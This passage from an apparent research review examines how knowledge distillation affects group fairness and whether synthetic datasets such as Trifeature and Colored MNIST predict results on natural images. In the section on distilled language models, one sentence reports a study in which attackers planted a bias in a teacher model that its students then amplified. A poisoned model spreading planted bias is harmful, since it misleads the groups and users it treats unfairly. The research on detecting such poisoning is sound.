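| Base | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| Large | 1.9 | −0.5 |

The "medium" and "tiny" ResNets are ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, the same pair that Mohammadshahi and Ioannou used on CelebA. Their distilled students had smaller gaps between young and older faces when recognising smiles and eyeglasses. The task may explain the different results, because blond men are very rare in CelebA and gender is a strong clue to blond hair.

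*Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) had earlier tested distillation on ImageNet, using six teacher-student pairings of ResNets with 18, 34 or 50 layers. Compared with the non-distilled student, distillation changed average accuracy by less than half a percentage point, but it lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes in all six pairings, by 0.4 to 3.8 points.

Distillation did no such harm on CIFAR-100, where accuracy on the worst class rose from 45.7% to 49.0%. Lukasik and colleagues then removed pictures until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest. Distillation still raised average accuracy, from 43.2% to 45.4%, but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes from 2.3% to 0.9%. On a similarly imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on the worst class. Rarity alone therefore doesn't predict harm, perhaps because a network can learn some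 classes from a few examples.

They also used the Adult records to distil 500 decision trees into one. The student's true positive rate rose by 8.4 points for men and 2.4 for women, so men gained 6 points more. This widened the gap if men already had the higher rate.

Their result for Black women is much weaker. Accuracy on high-earning Black women fell by 2.381%, which one extra mistake among 42 people would produce. In the 2022 version of *Teacher's Pet*, Lukasik and colleagues added a proof that distillation can harm underrepresented groups in certain regression problems, where the model predicts a number instead of a class.

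### What a student copies from its teacher

Lukasik and colleagues attribute the harm to confident mistakes by the teacher. On the imbalanced CIFAR-100, they sorted the classes into ten sets by the teacher's accuracy. In five of the sets, the teacher on average gave some wrong class a higher probability than the right one. The student learned to match this teacher and generally did even worse on those classes.

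Their remedy gives the teacher a separate weight $\alpha_y$ for each class $y$:

$$\alpha_y = \max\left(0,\ \mathbb{E}\left[p_y - \bar{p}_{\text{other}}\right]\right)$$

Here $p_y$ is the teacher's probability for the correct class, $\bar{p}_{\text{other}}$ is its average probability for the other classes, and the expectation is over held-out examples of class $y$. If these average 0.6 and 0.1, the teacher's weight is 0.5. If $p_y$ is lower on average than $\bar{p}_{\text{other}}$ for a class, the teacher's weight is zero and the student learns that class from the labels alone. On the imbalanced CIFAR-100, this weighting raised accuracy on the ten worst classes to 4.2%, compared with 0.9% for ordinary distillation and 2.3% for training on labels alone.

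*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) examined how students copy their teacher's errors, using more than 4,000 models across images, sound and text. The main students had the same design and starting weights as the teacher, so limited capacity couldn't explain a failure to copy it. Students often copied the teacher only a little. When they copied it substantially, their agreement with it rose more on inputs the teacher got wrong than on inputs it got right.

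Part of that imbalance may arise because agreement on mistakes had more room to rise. Suppose an independently trained network agrees with the teacher on 95% of the inputs the teacher gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong. Distillation can then add at most 5 percentage points to the agreement on correct answers but 50 to the agreement on mistakes. The extra shared mistakes still matter for fairness if the teacher makes more of them for one group.

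*Model-to-Data Distillation for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes distilling a graph network by changing the features an MLP trains on. When the teacher was designed to be fair, the MLP's DPD and its gap in true positive rates shrank on all three datasets, one of which was simulated.

But close agreement with a fair teacher doesn't guarantee a fair student. If a student and teacher disagree on at most a share $d$ of the people in each group, then

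$$\text{DPD}_{\text{student}} \le \text{DPD}_{\text{teacher}} + 2d$$

With 5% disagreement, a teacher's DPD of 4 points could become 14 in the student, if the student gives more positive predictions to one group and fewer to the other.

Chai and colleagues' results suggest that copying isn't the whole explanation. If their teacher was less fair than the non-distilled student, copying its errors should have made the distilled student less fair. They think the benefit comes from soft labels, which are probabilities instead of a yes or no.

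One experiment tested soft labels without a teacher on New Adult, which records each person's actual income. People with incomes near $50,000 got labels near 0.5, instead of everyone above that threshold getting a 1 and everyone else a 0. The EOD fell from 13.2 to 10.1 points for race and from 16.7 to 12.4 for gender, with almost no loss of accuracy. Random soft labels helped much less, which suggests that the labels need to indicate which cases are close to the threshold.

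Chai and colleagues explain this as a form of reweighting. For two classes with raw scores $z_1$ and $z_0$, a true label $y$ and a teacher's probability $\hat{y}^t$, the soft label changes the student's loss by

$$\Delta = \alpha\,(y - \hat{y}^t)(z_1 - z_0)$$

The loss rises on examples that the student classifies correctly, especially where the teacher has low confidence, and falls on those it gets wrong. Chai and colleagues conclude that training puts more weight on hard examples the student can get right. But a higher loss doesn't always push the student towards the correct answer. If the soft label gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 and the student already gives it 0.9, training lowers the student's probability. A simpler explanation is that soft labels stop the student from becoming overconfident.

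### Size and data

Larger teachers don't reliably produce fairer students. In the spurious-gap experiments with ordinary training, replacing a medium-sized teacher with the next size up raised the smallest student's gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Students matched their teachers more closely when the two were similar in size. Distilling in stages, from each size to the next one down, reduced the average difference between teachers' and students' spurious gaps from 12.7 to 9.9 points.

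Size can't be the only cause, though. In the Trifeature experiment, distillation reduced the EOD even with a very small student and a much larger teacher. Lukasik and colleagues' ImageNet results showed no clear link between the difference in size and the harm to the worst classes.

Changing the training data made a bigger difference. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* trained teachers and students on images with equal numbers in each group and on sentence pairs filtered to remove misleading clues. This cut distillation's average effect on the spurious gap from 2.2 points to 0.5. If 2.2 points is the effect on imbalanced data and 0.5 is the method's own effect, about three-quarters of the harm came from an interaction between the method and the data.

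That split is rough because the new sentence data also differed in other ways, but it suggests why distillation showed no harm on Trifeature, whose shapes and colours are uncorrelated. It also fits the face recognition results, where the real training faces were balanced by ethnic group and distillation narrowed the gaps in accuracy.

### Temperature

None of the fairness results above compare different temperatures. Chai and colleagues chose the temperature that gave the best validation accuracy. Lukasik and colleagues used 0.9 on ImageNet, which makes the teacher's probabilities slightly sharper, and chose from 1 to 5 on the CIFAR datasets. Their students might have been fairer at a temperature of 10.

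Recent work on accuracy gives reason to doubt that one temperature suits every student. Frank and Davis (2026), in *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation*, tried nine temperatures from 1 to 40 on photographs of pets and on CIFAR-100. They also varied the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights during training. With the SGD optimiser, low temperatures gave better accuracy after short training and high ones after long training. Larger batches delayed this switch. With AdamW, another optimiser, accuracy depended much less on temperature.

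After long training, accuracy usually rose up to a temperature of about 10 and then levelled off. The fairness gains on Trifeature also peaked around 10 but shrank at 20 to 40, which Mohammadshahi and Ioannou attribute to nearly uniform probabilities. Frank and Davis found that students learned more from the teacher's real probabilities than from versions with the differences between unlikely classes removed or shuffled, even at high temperatures, where those differences were as small as 0.0001. Because nearly uniform probabilities can still be useful, short training is another possible reason for the decline on Trifeature.

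Researchers also disagree about whether a higher temperature makes a student more like its teacher. On ImageNet, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou found that students trained at higher temperatures were more like the teacher in which classes they classified well or poorly. Mason-Williams and colleagues found less copying at higher temperatures. The two papers use different measures, and two models can have the same accuracy on a class while misclassifying different pictures. Mason-Williams and colleagues' printed loss also lacks the $T^2$ correction. If their experiments omitted it too, the teacher's influence would have been weaker at high temperatures.

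Their experiments included a control that the Trifeature study lacked, in which they replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class. This removes all information about the image, yet it often improved accuracy more than real distillation did. On Trifeature, with the teacher's weight at 0.8, the combined target would be 0.28 for the correct shape and 0.08 for each of the other nine. If a student trained this way were as fair as the one distilled at temperature 10, the teacher's knowledge wouldn't be needed to explain the improvement in fairness.

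### Distilled language models

Recent studies of language models have found harm from distillation, but seldom measure the same thing as DPD or EOD. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-tuned models. On harmless prompts, the distilled models gave stereotyped answers 10.5% of the time, against 4.9% for the others. On another set of prompts, the rates were 8.8% and 1.8%. The difference in toxic answers on harmless prompts was smaller, at 20.3% for the distilled models and 17.7% for the others.

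A proper baseline would be a non-distilled student that learns the same reasoning tasks from answers that didn't come from the teacher. An instruction-tuned model isn't such a student, so we can't tell whether the extra stereotyping comes from the teacher, the reasoning examples or further training of any kind.

Distillation can also increase bias. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) found that when attackers planted a bias in a teacher model, its students could show it more often than the teacher did.

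In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) studied truthfulness and ethical judgment, which can get worse even when a student performs well on its main task. They repaired students of GPT-2 and Qwen models without access to the original distillation data. The GPT-2 students' scores improved by 5.3% to 8.6% on ethics and 1.6% to 4.8% on truthfulness, with little effect on how well they predicted text. Some of the damage is therefore reversible, but these scores don't compare how the models treat different groups of people.

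Wang (2026) argues in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that developers should report such losses rather than assume a student matching the teacher's main score has kept the teacher's other abilities. The paper lists treatment of subgroups among these losses. For fairness, such a report would be more useful if it also included a student trained without distillation.

### Which Trifeature findings carry over

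Distilled students also had smaller gaps than non-distilled ones in face recognition with balanced training data, at least when researchers measured the gap as a difference in accuracy. The same was true in all six of Chai and colleagues' comparisons, which used natural data without balancing the groups. The result did not hold on average in the spurious-gap experiments, and Lukasik and colleagues found a similar failure for hard classes. Trifeature is thus a reasonable guide to the direction of the effect when group and label are nearly unrelated and the teacher has no serious weakness on one group, but a poor one when a strong misleading clue is present.

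The Trifeature result doesn't predict how a student will compare with its teacher, because the teacher made no errors. Its EOD was therefore zero, and no student could have a smaller one. On other data, students have had both larger and smaller gaps than their teachers, and which has the larger gap can depend on whether researchers measure it as a difference or a ratio.

Only Mohammadshahi and Ioannou have tested how temperature affects group gaps. A good test would be to train students at temperatures of 1, 5, 10 and 40 on a task with a strong misleading clue, such as predicting blond hair in CelebA, with both short and long training. It should include a student trained without distillation and one trained on uniform probabilities, and report each group's accuracy as well as the gap.

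## Do synthetic datasets predict which features and methods win on natural data?

Synthetic datasets have a mixed record of predicting both which attribute a network will rely on in natural data and which training method will work best there. Networks tend to rely on whichever attribute is simplest to learn, in both synthetic drawings and photographs, but researchers can't tell from the drawings which attribute of a photograph will be simplest. Rankings of training methods on synthetic data have sometimes held up well on natural data and sometimes reversed.

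### Attributes that predict the label equally well

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images in which several attributes each predicted the label perfectly. For example, every training image with label 1 might be a small red square, every one with label 2 a medium green ellipse, and every one with label 3 a large blue heart. A network could learn these labels from size, colour or shape. To find out which it used, the researchers tested it on new combinations, such as a small blue ellipse. An answer of 1 would mean it used size, 2 shape, and 3 colour.

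The test set contains every combination equally often. With $m$ attributes that each take $L$ values, the network's score for attribute $k$ is

$$\text{acc}_k = \frac{1}{L^m}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_m} P\big(f(X_{i_1,\dots,i_m}) = i_k\big)$$

where $f$ is the network and $X_{i_1,\dots,i_m}$ is an image with those attribute values. A network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour. It scores $1/L$ for every other attribute, because the answers still match by coincidence.

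Scimeca and colleagues used a four-colour version of dSprites with three labels and the UTKFace photographs with two labels. They trained a fully connected network, a 20-layer ResNet and a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns how they relate. They trained each network ten times from different random starting points.

On dSprites, all three networks scored close to 100% for colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored only 33% for each of the other attributes, while the ResNet also learned a little about scale, shape and orientation, in that order. On UTKFace, all three networks favoured ethnicity, followed by gender and then age, but no attribute dominated as colour had on dSprites. When the researchers let the favoured attribute vary at random, the networks favoured the next attribute instead, which was scale on dSprites and gender on UTKFace.

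In a follow-up, *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained 100 ResNet-18s on dSprites and 100 on UTKFace, and found that these preferences were consistent. Colour scored highest in all 100 dSprites models, and ethnicity scored highest in all 100 UTKFace models.

This matters for fairness because if ethnicity and age predict a label equally well in a real dataset, a network will probably rely more on ethnicity than on age.

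### Why ethnicity came first

Scimeca and colleagues connect the two datasets directly by concluding that "DNNs are drawn to utilizing skin color", but their experiment doesn't show this because UTKFace has labels for ethnicity, not skin colour. People in different ethnic categories also differ in hair and facial features, and perhaps in the lighting and background of their photographs. With only two labels, they could also use only two of UTKFace's five ethnic categories at a time, and skin colour separates some pairs much better than others. Changing the skin tone in otherwise identical test faces would test the claim directly.

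Age was also at a disadvantage because the researchers split it into two categories at the middle of its range, so people just above and just below the cut look almost the same. Ethnicity and gender were not split this way.

The UTKFace results were also puzzling because the networks were close to perfect on new faces in which all the attributes agreed, yet no single attribute accounted for their answers on the other faces. Scimeca and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks also used an unlabelled attribute. That is plausible in photographs, but a network could also produce this pattern by following the majority of the three labelled attributes. It would then be right whenever all three agree, and it would score 75% for each attribute, because an attribute differs from the majority only when both of the others disagree with it. To distinguish the two explanations, the researchers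 could compare the networks' answers on faces with the same three labels. A network that follows the majority should nearly always give those faces the same answer, while a network that uses, say, the background should not.

They attribute the preferences themselves to simplicity. They looked for the smallest version of the ResNet that could learn each dSprites attribute with less than 1% error on the training images.

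| Attribute | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

This is exactly the order in which the ResNet preferred them. Earlier theoretical work suggests why. If someone sets a network's weights at random, the probability that it computes a particular function $f$ has an upper limit that shrinks exponentially with the function's complexity $\tilde{K}(f)$:

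$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that don't depend on $f$. Simple functions take up far more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to end at one of them. Another of the researchers' measures, how far they could disturb a trained network's weights before retraining led it to a different attribute, gave nearly the same order, with shape and scale swapped.

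They didn't estimate complexity for ethnicity, gender or age, so nobody knows whether the explanation holds for faces. Hermann and Lampinen's Trifeature results are consistent with the explanation, because networks always favoured the attribute that was easier to decode before training. If either complexity or decodability before training is a good predictor on photographs, researchers could use the photographs to predict which attribute a network will favour, without assuming that ethnicity behaves like the colour of a heart in a synthetic image.

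### Texture or shape

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether image networks rely mainly on texture or shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, and between 17% and 43% for three other networks.

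This preference depended on the training data. The researchers repainted the ImageNet training photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose shape 81% of the time.

On Trifeature, networks trained on labels represented shape better than texture when both predicted the label, which seems to be the opposite of the original finding of texture bias. But that finding depends on the test images, and *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies three problems with those images.

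- The "texture" of an object also brought along its colours and parts of its outline.
- The texture filled the background as well as the object, which gave it a larger share of the image.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. Cutting the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts its overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid disrupts local shapes too. A smoothing filter reduces texture, and greyscale removes colour. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

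| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |

They conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces the dependence. The comparison between the two ResNet-50s is convincing, since both were given the same altered images. The comparison between shape and texture is weaker because the alterations weren't equally strong. By the researchers' measures, the filter left 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have done as much damage as the shuffle.

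Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also object that many of the original images are unrecognisable, which Geirhos and colleagues had noted in 2018. When networks could choose from all of ImageNet's labels, they named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, on average. A ratio of those figures leaves out the other three-quarters of the images.

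Kim and colleagues made new images that show either a shape or a texture clearly, for classes that people recognise by one or the other. They scored each network's sensitivity to shape and to texture by the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct label in the network's list of guesses. A network that puts the correct label first, second and fourth on three images scores (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58. Texture preference is then

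$$\frac{\text{texture sensitivity}}{\text{shape sensitivity} + \text{texture sensitivity}}$$

For a standard ResNet-50, texture preference was 0.77 on the old images and 0.49 on the new ones.

The choice of test images also changed the apparent effect of adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny alterations designed to fool it. On the old images, it seemed to increase the preference for shape more than methods intended to do so, but on the new ones it had no significant effect. Kim and colleagues treat this as evidence for their images partly because they expected it, which is a weak reason. They also chose classes that shape or texture makes easy to identify, so a preference of 0.49 may not describe how the network treats ordinary photographs.

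The most useful feature also varies between natural datasets, so no synthetic dataset could predict a single preference that holds for all of them. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same type of network on other kinds of image, it depended more on colour in medical images and more on texture in aerial and satellite images. Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, found that colour contributed most to classifying a collection of bird photographs, while shape contributed most to recognising boats in another collection.

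### Which benchmarks agree about training methods

Researchers use benchmarks, which are datasets with an agreed way of scoring, to compare the many training methods that aim to stop networks from using misleading clues. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun compared published results for 22 of these methods in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024), scored by accuracy on the worst-performing group. Methods that did well on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, tended to do badly on NICO++, a set of photographs of animals, plants and objects in different settings. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++.

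Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark.

1. **Ordinary training fails.** A network trained in the usual way must do worse on some groups than on others, or there is nothing to fix.
2. **Methods get different scores.** If every method scores about the same, the benchmark can't help anyone choose.
3. **Similar benchmarks agree.** A benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and less like those that differ from it.

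The third requirement needs a measure of similarity, and they propose one called $K$. They train the same network twice. The ordinary version minimises the average error. The reweighted version gives each image a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, so it gains less from a clue that works only for the large groups. $K$ compares the probabilities that the two versions give to the correct labels $Y$ of the images $X$ in the worst-performing test group:

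$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{ordinary}})}$$

The published values are small, which suggests they are averages per image. If the ordinary network typically gives the correct label a probability of 0.2 and the reweighted network gives it 0.6, $K$ is log 3, or about 1.1. If the clue makes no difference, $K$ is near zero.

A correlation coefficient would measure only how often the clue and the label go together. $K$ also depends on how easily the network can detect the clue and how hard the real task is. Bell and colleagues changed $K$ in Waterbirds while the correlation stayed the same. Adding noise to the backgrounds lowered $K$ because the clue became harder to use, while adding noise to the birds raised it because the clue became more useful to the network.

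The table shows some of their results. The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column shows how much agreement with other benchmarks falls per unit of difference in $K$, so higher is better.

| Benchmark | Images | K | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Handwritten digits with added colour | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
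| Waterbirds | Birds placed on new backgrounds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (blond hair) | Face photographs | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| MetaShift | Photographs of cats and dogs | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | Photographs of objects | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

A synthetic benchmark can be valid. Colored MNIST, in which the colour of a digit is a misleading clue to its label, separated the methods about as well as real chest X-rays did. ImageNetBG met none of the three requirements, even though it consists of real photographs. That may be partly because it came without group labels, so methods that need them had to use the class labels instead.

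Waterbirds' high score in the last column deserves some caution because Bell and colleagues also made a near-copy, Citybirds, which has urban and rural backgrounds and the same $K$ of 1.32. Two datasets this similar will naturally agree with each other, which raises both scores.

### Choosing the closest benchmark

To choose a method for a new dataset, Bell and colleagues recommend calculating the dataset's $K$, finding the valid benchmark with the closest $K$, and using the method that did best on that benchmark. They tested this on eight datasets against choosing the method with the best average, either over all benchmarks or over only the valid ones. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group.

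| New dataset | Best on all benchmarks | Best on valid benchmarks | Best on closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.4 (CheXpert) |
| CheXpert | 71.8 | 74.2 | 74.0 (Citybirds) |
| Citybirds | 89.5 | 88.2 | 88.5 (Waterbirds) |
| Colored MNIST | 70.8 | 71.0 | 71.1 (Waterbirds) |
| MetaShift | 75.9 | 80.0 | 72.3 (Colored MNIST) |
| NICO++ | 33.3 | 35.6 | 35.6 (MetaShift) |
| Waterbirds | 84.8 | 85.6 | 86.7 (Citybirds) |
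| Dollar Street | 58.7 | 58.8 | 59.3 (NICO++) |

Bell and colleagues count five successes out of eight for choosing the method that did best on the closest benchmark, but one of these, NICO++, is a tie. This rule gained about 0.3 points on average over using the method that was best across all benchmarks. The simpler rule of choosing the method that was best across valid benchmarks gained about 0.8. Discarding bad benchmarks seems to help more than looking for a similar one.

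Dollar Street, the collection of household photographs from around the world, was the most realistic test. The closest benchmark's method raised accuracy in the worst-performing region by 0.6 points over the usual practice, but each result comes from three training runs, and a difference that small could easily be luck. Dollar Street's $K$ is also low, so misleading clues probably aren't the main reason networks do worse in some regions, and we can't expect a method designed to remove such clues to help much.

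Colored MNIST was used to choose the method for real photographs only once, in the MetaShift row, and the result was by far the worst of the three. It was the closest valid benchmark available, but it was not close, since its $K$ is 0.80 and MetaShift's is 0.18. However, Colored MNIST and Waterbirds had the same best method out of 22, and their $K$ values differ by only slightly less.

### Direct comparisons of synthetic and natural images

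The follow-up by Scimeca and colleagues includes a small test of whether method rankings carry over from synthetic to natural data, although that wasn't its purpose. They tried five ways of training 100 networks to make different predictions from one another on extra images, so that some would use attributes other than the one networks usually rely on. The table shows the percentage of networks that still relied most on colour in dSprites and ethnicity in UTKFace when the extra images came from the original datasets.

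| Method | Still favoured colour | Still favoured ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| div | 91 | 92 |
| cross | 90 | 81 |
| l2 | 78 | 62 |
| kl | 68 | 59 |
| l1 | 67 | 63 |

The three methods that moved more networks away from colour also moved more away from ethnicity. They had the same drawback on both datasets, which was a large loss of accuracy. Spearman's rank correlation summarises the agreement between two rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of method $i$ and there are $n$ methods,

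$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation between the five methods' results on the shapes and on the faces is 0.7, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. It is 0.9 when an image generator supplied the extra images. Five methods are too few for a firm conclusion, but the shapes would have been a good guide to the faces. The researchers had built the same perfect correlation into both training sets, which probably helped.

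The largest recent test, *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026), ranked 24 face recognition models on 12 sets of computer-generated faces and 7 sets of real ones. The two best synthetic sets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the real sets, only slightly lower than the real sets had with one another. The worst, ControlFace10k, had a correlation of −0.52, so models that did better on real faces tended to do worse on it. ControlFace10k and SynMulti-PIE, which also matched the real rankings poorly, were the only two of the 12 synthetic sets designed for testing.

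Generated faces needed some resemblance to real ones, but the closest resemblance didn't give the best ranking. By a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, CemiFace was closer to real photographs than Vec2Face was, yet its average rank correlation was only 0.65. Some of the 24 models were also trained on faces from the same generators as some of the test sets, which may have given them an unfair advantage on those sets. The study ranked models by overall error rate, and a test set that ranks them correctly on that could still rank them wrongly on the gaps between groups.

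Similar appearance was also an unreliable guide in street scenes. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested models that label every pixel of an image, using both artificial weather effects and photographs taken in real bad weather. Average performance on the artificial effects correlated with performance in real conditions (0.76), but results for individual effects varied a lot.

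| Artificial effect | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial snow was the best predictor, even though it looks quite unlike real snow to a person. Artificial frost was a better predictor for real fog than artificial fog was. To predict well, an artificial effect evidently needs to cause the model the same kind of difficulty as the real condition, which is hard to judge from the effect's name or appearance.

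Results on artificial effects can also make a field look more advanced than it is. *ODP-Bench* (2025) evaluates ten algorithms that estimate how accurate a model will be on new, unlabelled images. Many did well on images with artificial noise or blur, the kind earlier studies had used most. Fewer than half did well on new images that differed because people had collected them differently.

### What has to match

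These studies suggest that a synthetic result is most likely to carry over when the following match between the two datasets.

**The link between attribute and label** should be about equally strong in the synthetic and natural datasets. *CNS-Bench* (2025) shows that the ranking of image classifiers can change as a distortion such as low contrast gets stronger, so a ranking at one strength may not hold at another.

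**How easy the attribute is compared with the target** depends on the network as well as the images. A network given only greyscale images can't use colour, however well colour predicts the label. An attribute called "colour" in both datasets may not be equally easy in both, as the skin-colour claim illustrates.

A method's advantage can shrink as the amount of training data grows. In experiments on Colored MNIST in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), the best practical method beat ordinary training by 5.5 points with 500 training images but by only 1.5 points with 2,000, although the order of the methods stayed the same. A large benefit on a small synthetic dataset may therefore be hardly noticeable on a large natural one.

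A synthetic dataset that ranks models correctly by overall accuracy may still rank them incorrectly by EOD or worst-group accuracy.

The same 2026 paper argues that Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds have simple misleading clues whose link to the label changes sharply between training and testing. Methods that use group labels do well under those conditions, but they may not work where the changes are subtle and involve many features at once.

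Balanced Trifeature is far from all three. Its groups are the same size, so reweighting gives every image the same weight, and the two networks in the formula for $K$ differ only by chance. $K$ is therefore close to zero, compared with 2.39 for blond hair in CelebA. Based on $K$ alone, we should not have expected a distillation result from balanced Trifeature to hold for blond hair, and on average it didn't.

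A similar $K$ isn't sufficient either. Dollar Street's $K$ is also low, but its gaps between regions may come from unfamiliar objects or unequal difficulty, and balanced Trifeature may have little of either. Researchers who want to predict results on a particular set of photographs could instead adjust Trifeature to resemble it, by raising the correlation between shape and colour and blurring the shapes until $K$ and each group's accuracy are similar to those on the photographs. Comparing how several training methods rank on the two sets would then be a fair test of whether the synthetic set predicts results on the photographs.
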